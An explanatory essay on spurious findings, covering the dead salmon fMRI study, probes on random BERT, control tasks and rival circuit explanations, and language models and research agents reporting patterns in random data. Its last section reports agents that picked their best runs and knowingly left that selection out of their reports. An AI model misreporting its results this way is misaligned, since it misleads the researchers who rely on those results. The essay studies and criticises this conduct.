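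The scanner, a functional MRI machine, divides the head into thousands of small blocks called voxels and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs in short batches separated by rests, and asked it what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling. They then tested whether each voxel's signal was stronger during the photographs than during the rests. A cluster of voxels in the brain cavity passed this test at *p* < 0.001, as did a smaller group in the spinal column. In a living person, researchers could have mistaken a cluster like this for a region that helps people understand each other's emotions.

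The number of tests explains this result. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of 0.001 we would expect 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 false positives. The researchers counted only groups of at least three neighbouring voxels, but this helps less than it seems to because false positives tend to clump. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, partly because the analysis blurs the image slightly.

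### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 130,000 voxels and an overall level of 5%, each voxel's p-value has to be below 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive in the scan is at most 5%.

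Such a strict threshold also rejects many real effects. Bennett and colleagues think it may be too strict for most brain scans, because neighbouring voxels partly repeat each other, so a scan contains far fewer than 130,000 independent measurements. They used two milder corrections. One accounts for the image's smoothness when estimating how high a chance peak is likely to be. The other, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Neither left any significant voxels in the salmon, even when the researchers relaxed the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

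Every major analysis program already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In 2008, 74% of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, a comic award for research that makes people laugh and then think. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

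### BERT with random weights

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) repeated the demonstration with a randomly weighted BERT in place of the fish. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations of all the tokens in each sentence. They then looked for signs of the review's sentiment (favourable or unfavourable).

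In one analysis, they calculated the principal components of each layer's activations, the directions in which the sentences spread out most. They then tested whether a sentence's position along each component correlated with its sentiment. Several components had correlations with *p* below 0.05, which they marked on a chart. In the other analysis, they trained a probe on each layer's activations, and the probes predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

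The marked correlations resemble the salmon's active voxels. Suppose the chart covers ten components in each of BERT's 12 layers, which makes 120 tests. At a threshold of *p* = 0.05, an average of six would pass by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be 99.8%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 reaches that threshold. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which requires a correlation of about 0.20, so correlations just above 0.11 would no longer be significant.

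The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with *k* × 0.05/120, and accepts every result up to the last one within its limit. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0011 and 0.02, and the rest are far above their limits. The first four limits are about 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0013 and 0.0017, so three results pass, but only one would pass Bonferroni. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses this method because a few false leads are acceptable in exploratory research.

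Some of the correlations in the BERT chart might survive either correction, though Méloux and colleagues call them spurious. The probe's success means that the activations carry information about sentiment, and some of that information could lie along a single component. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, so a chance correlation in one layer may well reappear in the next. Finding the same correlation in several layers would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

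### What the probe detects

Chance is a poor explanation for the probe's success. A probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labels on 300 sentences perfectly, so its accuracy on its training sentences is uninformative. Méloux and colleagues therefore used cross-validation, training the probe on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every sentence had been in a test set. A probe that had only memorised its training sentences would score about 50% on the test sets.

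The probe can do better because random weights still preserve information about which words a sentence contains. Suppose every word has its own random list of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the network simply averages the lists for a 20-word sentence. To check for "awful", the probe multiplies this average by the list for "awful", number by number, and adds up the results. If "awful" is present, it contributes 1/20, or 0.05. The other 19 words contribute only noise, typically about 0.008 in total, because two random lists of this length are almost at right angles. The contribution from "awful" is therefore about six times the typical noise. BERT's random layers do more than average, but much of this information can still pass through them, as in the random Pythia models.

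The probe then learns from the labels that "awful" is common in unfavourable reviews. Since the network supplies the words and the probe learns how they relate to sentiment, it is a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how well random networks preserve such information. On a standard sentiment test, three random ways of combining word vectors scored between 81.5% and 83.0%, while trained systems scored between 82.9% and 84.6%. Averaging the word vectors gave 80.0%. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) also found that an untrained network did very well when probed for linguistic properties.

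In both studies, however, the word vectors came from training on large amounts of text, so only the later processing was random. Probing a fully random BERT is harder because its vectors for "awful" and "dreadful" are unrelated, so what a probe learns about one word does not carry over to the other.

A correction for multiple tests can't expose the mistake, because the association is real. More refined corrections have the same limit. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares each autoencoder feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has no link of its own to the labels. It finds 129 features and keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to 10%. But if a feature in a random network responds to "awful", it could also pass this test, because it helps to predict sentiment.

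Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text is more informative. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict what a user's request requires, such as looking up information or changing something in the outside world. The probes for four language models correctly predicted all three tested properties for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary requests.

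A classifier might do well on such requests just by noticing words like "book" or "current", so the researchers also tested 220 requests with misleading words. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes beat the best classifier that didn't use the models' activations by 20 to 24 percentage points. The activations therefore contain more than a list of the words in the request. However, the models themselves were much less accurate than the probes when asked to classify ordinary requests.

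### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong. Estimation error means a limited sample gives the wrong answer, as with the chance correlations, and a larger sample would correct it. Misspecification means no explanation of the type considered fits well. For example, if a network represents sentiment by making exactly one of two activations high, a linear probe will miss this no matter how many reviews the probe is trained on.

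Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is correct. Finally, the measurement may not match the claim, for example when someone treats the probe's accuracy on the random BERT as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

### Comparison with many random networks

A direct way to find out what training contributed is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks. Méloux and colleagues calculate the *p*-value as

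*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks tried).

The added 1s count the trained network as a member of the group. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would rank first in a group of 21 one time in 21.

The first version of the paper uses 20 random networks. A trained network that beats them all gets *p* = 1/21, or 0.048, which is barely significant. If one random network does as well, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

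The researchers applied this test to sentiment probes, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. Earlier studies also found the most grammatical information in those layers, which makes the result more believable.

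BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though the sentiment result wasn't significant. With only 20 random networks, the result isn't significant if even one of them matches the trained network by luck. If the random networks' scores are normally distributed and the trained network scores two standard deviations above their average, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 will score as high. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, which suggests a real difference that the test was too weak to confirm.

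Testing 12 layers separately is another case of multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would require *p* to be at most 0.05/12, and the trained network would have to beat at least 239 random networks to reach that. With only 20 random networks, no layer could pass, even if it beat all of them.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The model's learned word embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised the layers above them, the R-squared fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. The model had therefore learned some geography in its layers, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. Someone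 who compared the last layer only with guessing would attribute all of it to the layers.

The right null comparison depends on the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations, which takes almost no computing time. This is a reasonable test of claims about single neurons, since a rotation mixes them together, but it is of little use for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score.

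Shuffling the labels is another common control, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to check whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance. The probe on the random BERT would pass this check, because it predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones. The paper therefore adds a control that predicts the labels from short strings of letters in the text, without using the model.

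*PhysSAE* (2026) found that shuffling was too easy a test for networks that solve physics equations. The quantities being tested change smoothly across space and time, and so do the activations of an untrained network. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every quantity passed easily. The paper instead compares each network with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and tests whether its score exceeds 95% of theirs.

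### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers can probe a random network to test what training adds to the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked instead how much a probe could learn by itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example, and "ran" always a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The control task uses the same sentences and the same set of tags as the real one. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

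selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives the percentage results for three probes on ELMo's first layer. Two of the probes are small neural networks with a hidden layer between the activations and the answer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
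| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise arbitrary tags for most words. Its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the probe could have reached much of that score by memorising each word's usual tag. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy and makes memorising harder. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help.

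Selectivity can also show that a network has learned something when accuracy doesn't. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the output. The probe was 96.3% accurate, almost the same as the 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the second layer. Individual words are harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must rely more on something else, such as how a word is used in its sentence.

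*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the way control tasks are built, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a rather different problem from real tagging.

The new probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it looked like the least selective method, but the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Random tags still depend on the word, and activations contain information about which word it is, so the activations also help with the control task.

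An alternative is to measure how hard the labels are to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A simple rule that works for thousands of words takes far fewer bits than a long list of memorised tags. The paper presents this measure as less sensitive than accuracy to probe settings.

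Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the question they are studying. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes reported in the main text did better than this control, so they detect more than position.

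### Explanations that fit equally well

A higher probe score on a trained network than on random ones shows only that training affected the score. A trained BERT has similar activations for "awful" and "dreadful", for example, which helps a probe with words that were rare in its training sentences. The probe could therefore score higher on BERT than on every random network even if BERT never works out whether a review is favourable. Méloux and colleagues accept this objection and call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". They are more concerned that incompatible explanations of a trained network may fit equally well.

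They illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy the input. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input. A researcher who holds *B* at 0 finds that the output is still correct and may conclude that *A* produces it. Another researcher holds *A* at 0 and reaches the same conclusion about *B*. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. It also rules out the correct explanation, which includes both nodes.

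A researcher can settle the question by changing a node, but not by making more observations of the network's normal behaviour. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation based only on *B*. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the explanation based only on *A* in the same way.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations for a slightly larger network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs) and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps, such as AND and OR, in about 536 different ways.

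They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for each inside the network. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1. Both procedures they tried matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers altered its activations to see whether the output changed as predicted. This test is more demanding than observing a network's normal behaviour, but it still did not single out one explanation.

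As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by searching for circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and nobody can search every circuit in a large network. But the problem isn't confined to logic puzzles, because the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

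How much this matters is debatable. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer may likewise be satisfied with any explanation that predicts what a network will do. But rival explanations become a problem when they make different predictions about a change the engineer wants to make. In the network with two copies, removing *A* would not stop the behaviour, because *B* would still produce it.

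Something similar happens in real models. Méloux and colleagues cite 2023 work in which McGrath and others removed components that had seemed important and found that other parts compensated. McGrath's group called this the "hydra effect". In a large network, researchers may not know in advance which changes would separate the rival explanations, so Méloux and colleagues advise reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of choosing one.

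## Language models as readers of random data

Researchers use language models to describe a network's features and score the descriptions. They also increasingly use agents (language models that can run programs and choose their next step) to carry out and interpret whole experiments. If these models see patterns in noise, they could repeat the chartist's mistake thousands of times before a person checks the results. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency using short series of numbers in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. The title comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who thought that people naturally imagine more order in the world than there is.

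### Five numbers and a request for a rule

Ishikawa and colleagues made 724 series of whole numbers and showed five models the first five numbers of each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time, and others followed a rule except for a single number that was off by 1. Another 100 series were random draws from 1 to 99. The researchers asked each model to explain "the regularity" in the numbers in one sentence, then used o3 to judge every explanation.

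All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. They succeeded on an average of only 26.8% of the 100 random series, although the researchers also accepted "random" as a correct answer. For each model, the table shows how many of the random series it explained with a pattern, how many of those patterns o3 accepted, and how many series it explained with a pattern after a second prompt offered "random" as an answer.

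| Model | Patterns, first prompt | Accepted by o3 | Patterns, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 3 | 17 |
| o3 | 72 | 24 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 29 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 14 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 0 | 14 |

Most of the patterns given in response to the first prompt don't fit the numbers. For the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 described the numbers as alternately rising by 31 and falling by 24, but the fourth number would then be 40, not 25. The chartist's error was different because the head-and-shoulders pattern really did appear on the coin-flip chart.

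The patterns that o3 accepted are closer to his error. For example, o3 described 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interleaved series, one falling by 27 (86, 59, 32) and the other rising by 24 (24, 48). The description is accurate, but the rising series is meaningless because any two numbers differ by some amount, and the falling series is a coincidence. Three random numbers from 1 to 99 are evenly spaced about one time in 198, so the chance of at least one such case among 100 series is 40%. Ishikawa and colleagues count this answer as a success, so their success rate understates how often the models named a pattern in random numbers, which was 87% of the series on average.

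Some rule will always fit five numbers. For example, a polynomial with powers up to the fourth can pass through any five points. The one through 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 gives −68 as the next number, which is impossible for a draw from 1 to 99. Asking the models to predict the sixth number would be a better test, since a rule made to fit five random numbers will usually fail on the next one.

When o3 judged its own 100 answers for the random series, it accepted only 52. Of those, 28 were the answer "random", so it accepted 24 of the 72 patterns it had named. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced patterns that it recognised as wrong. This conclusion is a little too strong, because o3 judged the answers in a separate task whose prompt revealed how each series was generated, information it didn't have when it named the patterns. Having o3 review its answers might still catch many of the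 errors, but a fair test would have to leave that information out of the prompt.

The o3 model is also an imperfect judge. In a trial with 21 explanations, it disagreed with the researchers only once about whether an explanation was acceptable. But the trial covered just four series and was too small to rule out an error rate of 20%.

### "Random" as an allowed answer

Malkiel apparently didn't offer his friend "random" as an answer. The first prompt was even more leading, because asking a model to explain the regularity implies that there is one. In the second prompt, Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The average success rate on the random series rose from 26.8% to 78.0%, and GPT-4.1 classified 83 of the series as random, up from five. Much of the error therefore came from the wording of the prompt, at least for these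 models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate did not improve, going from 31% to 30%. It called 30 series random instead of 17, but o3 rejected all 70 patterns that Gemini still reported.

The second prompt did no harm on clearly regular series, but it did on nearly regular ones. For example, the gaps in the series 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 would grow by one each time if the second number were 7. With "random" as an option, o4-mini called 59 of 100 such series random, and o3 called 33 random. Ishikawa and colleagues also count these answers as successes, but a person would probably say the models had missed a real pattern.

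This makes o4-mini's low rate of false patterns less impressive. On Long and Kay's measure of sensitivity, which compares how often a viewer reports a pattern when there is one and when there isn't, o3 scores about 1.6 on these two kinds of series and o4-mini about 1.2, a difference that could be due to chance. o4-mini reported patterns less often, but was apparently no better at telling the two kinds of series apart.

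### Companies with more and fewer reports

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology. Between 91 and 99 people completed each task, and most models gave 100 answers.

In the investment task, the participant chooses which of two companies' stock to buy after reading 24 reports about one company (16 good, 8 bad) and 12 about the other (8 good, 4 bad). In a similar task, the participant chooses a teammate from one of two groups of animals, one with 18 good and 8 bad deeds and the other with 9 good and 4 bad. In the third task, the participant reads about two suspicious coincidences and rates how likely the events are to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means "uncertain".

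The table gives results for people, the three newest models and the average of all nine models. The first two columns show how often people and models chose the company or group with fewer reports.

| Reader | Smaller company | Smaller animal group | Rating of coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 13% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 12% | 6.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23% | 17% | 6.46 |
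| Average of nine models | 31% | 15% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result in the first two tasks because two thirds of the reports about each company are good, and the shares in the two animal groups are also equal. They interpret a lower figure as an illusion that good reports belong with the larger company. On this reading, GPT-5 is far more prone to the illusion than people are, while GPT-5.2 is about as prone as people in the company task and much more prone in the animal task.

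But a preference for the company with more reports isn't clearly a mistake. Suppose an investor starts with no idea of a company's true share of good reports and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *g* good reports out of *n*, the expected share is

(*g* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is 17/26, or 0.654, for the company with 24 reports and 9/14, or 0.643, for the other. The first estimate is also more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.12. Both differences favour the company with more reports, and a cautious investor would especially care about the smaller standard deviation.

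The advantage is tiny, since on these assumptions the company with more reports has only about a 52% chance of having the higher share. But the task requires a choice, so a model that always acted on this advantage would choose the smaller company 0% of the time and appear to have the strongest possible illusion. The advantage can also reverse under a different starting assumption. An investor who expected about 80% of reports to be good, and gave that expectation as much weight as ten reports, would estimate 0.706 for the larger company and 0.727 for the smaller one. The task therefore has no single correct answer, and a low percentage doesn't show that a model has reasoned badly.

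One of the researchers' controls is stronger evidence against the models. They gave the larger company 14 good and 8 bad reports and left the smaller one at 8 and 4, so the smaller company had the better record by either method of calculation. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company only 41% of the time and GPT-4o only 35%. Caution could still justify these choices, since the expected shares differ by less than two percentage points.

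In another control, both companies had the same number of reports and the same share of good ones. GPT-5.2 chose the originally smaller company 43% of the time, the same as in the main test, so the number of reports had no visible effect on its investment choices. Group size did affect its choices between animal groups. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller group 12% of the time in the main test, but chose the originally smaller group 41% of the time when the two were equal.

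The design also did not allow for the most sensible answer, that the reports give little reason to prefer either company. Mai and colleagues excluded non-committal and invalid answers, which removed six of GPT-5's 100 investment answers and none of GPT-5.2's.

The third task is harder to interpret because nobody knows the correct rating. In one story, the families of the owners of three rival construction companies stay at the same guest house, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Someone who suspects price-fixing isn't obviously mistaken. A better sign of overconfidence is that GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories at 6.24, not far below the 6.98 it gave when the researchers added direct evidence of a connection. Its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events made a connection less likely, so it also responded to contrary evidence.

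Mai and colleagues also tried to weaken the effect by changing activations inside a small Llama model. They picked the ten sparse autoencoder features that changed most when they reminded the model to compare proportions, and adjusted the activations accordingly. The model then chose the smaller animal group 35% of the time instead of 17%. But adjusting ten randomly chosen features also raised the figure, to 29%. The six-point difference is only about one standard error, so the result is weak evidence that the ten selected features cause the preference.

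### Price charts with random futures

Ziyao Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, showed charts of real prices, without names or dates, to GPT-5.3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and three small open models. Each model gave the probability that the price would rise, with the option of not forecasting. Wang scored each chart twice, once as if the price had risen afterwards and once as if it had fallen, so the best possible forecast was 50% for every chart.

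All seven models' forecasts leaned towards the past trend. On average, GPT-5.3 gave a probability of a rise 13 percentage points higher for the 20% of charts with the strongest past rise than for the 20% with the weakest. The gap was 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 32 for one of the open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of the models gave forecasts as confident as that of Malkiel's friend, and GPT-5.3's were on average only 10 points from 50%.

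The models could not detect that Wang had separated the charts from the prices that actually followed, so some of this lean may reflect an assumption that real prices have momentum. Even so, 13 points is large compared with the average effect that Lo and colleagues found after a head and shoulders, about 0.04 standard deviations, which would change the chance of a rise by less than two points.

The formations themselves had less effect on the models' forecasts. Wang made pairs of charts that were identical except for a detail that matters to chartists, such as whether a breakout held on high trading volume or failed on low volume. The open models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86% to 96% of pairs. The commercial models changed their forecasts more often, but more than half of those changes went against the chartists' rules. A model that Wang trained for the task scored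 0.91 on the same pairs, where chance is 0.5, so the details were visible. The other models seem to have extended the chart's slope without reading the chart as a chartist would.

### Returns that contain no signal

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, November 2026) gave much newer models a task closer to Malkiel's, with computer-generated returns instead of coin flips. The agents were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the older open model Qwen3-32B. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight other series that might predict them. It could run programs and try forecasting methods, and then had to conclude whether its forecast would beat the simple average of past returns. It could also answer that it had found no predictability.

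In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted the returns. The models could answer "no", but Terra reported a successful forecast in 44% of these datasets, Qwen in 35%, Opus in 34% and Sol in 16%. A standard test that corrected for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%.

The agents' freedom to search probably contributed, since at least one of eight unrelated series will look significant at the 5% level about 34% of the time. The agents also had some bad luck. Of the 80 datasets Liu examined more closely, 51% contained at least one series that looked significant on its own, compared with 39% in a much larger simulated sample.

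Liu then added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table compares the three commercial agents with and without this rule. Detections are the percentage of the 80 datasets with a weak but real predictor in which the agent reported success. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

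| Agent | False positives, no rule (%) | False positives, rule (%) | Detections, no rule (%) | Detections, rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 34 | 3 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 | 59 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 | 1 | 71 | 15 |

Without the rule, a positive report from Opus roughly doubled the odds that a predictor existed; with it, such a report raised the odds about fifteenfold, though this figure is rough because it depends on only three false positives. The rule made Sol and Terra more cautious than they needed to be. Sol detected 6% of the real predictors and Terra 15%, while a standard test with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 25%.

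The agents' reports also depended on what the prompt led them to expect. In a separate experiment, Liu gave them the same data with different remarks about earlier research. Terra reported success in 34% of cases when told that prediction was very unlikely to work, and in 87% when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal. Some of these datasets did contain a signal, but the hopeful remark also produced more false positives in those that didn't.

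In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result with GPT-5.2-Codex. They took 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column separately to destroy any relationships between columns. The agent analysed each shuffled dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its average answers ranged from 7 to 32, so it usually reported, correctly, that there was nothing to find. The prompt probably helped by telling the agent to answer "no" when it found no consistent statistical significance.

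The agent still gave a strong yes in some of the shuffled runs. When Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses, they found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value. With the unshuffled data, every dataset had at least one run that supported a yes, but for six of the 11 datasets the runs taken together did not.

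People also disagree about real data. Rewolinski and colleagues compared the agent with 29 teams of human analysts who had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's, and the human answers varied more. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have done better on the shuffled data, because the human teams never saw it.

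### Agents that report their own experiments

An agent that runs its own experiments can also choose which results to keep. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise their analysis of a randomised experiment after seeing the outcomes. The revisions had roughly twice the false positive rate of the model's first proposal, which it made before seeing any outcomes. In some runs, revision turned a correct null result into a false discovery.

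Agents have also reported the best of several runs without making the selection clear. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without the improper selection. The agents' transcripts show that they knew what they were doing, so they failed to disclose the selection rather than misread noise.

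Reading the final report may not reveal such problems. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas drew different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, in line with their personas' beliefs. Most human reviewers still approved 78% of the reports. The data were real, so some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only one report can't tell how many other analyses would have contradicted it.

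*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) proposes making the null comparison part of the agent's work. Its system measures how much results vary between seeds, repeats promising experiments with new seeds, and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter.

At least one agent has used part of this approach in its own research. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to improve a small language model and could read the log of its earlier runs. Repeated runs of the same version differed by about 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Once its improvements were that small, the agent began to repeat runs before accepting a change. This is a single example, and the agent knew the log was real. There seems to be no published test in which current models read a mix of real and shuffled evaluation logs without knowing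 which are which.
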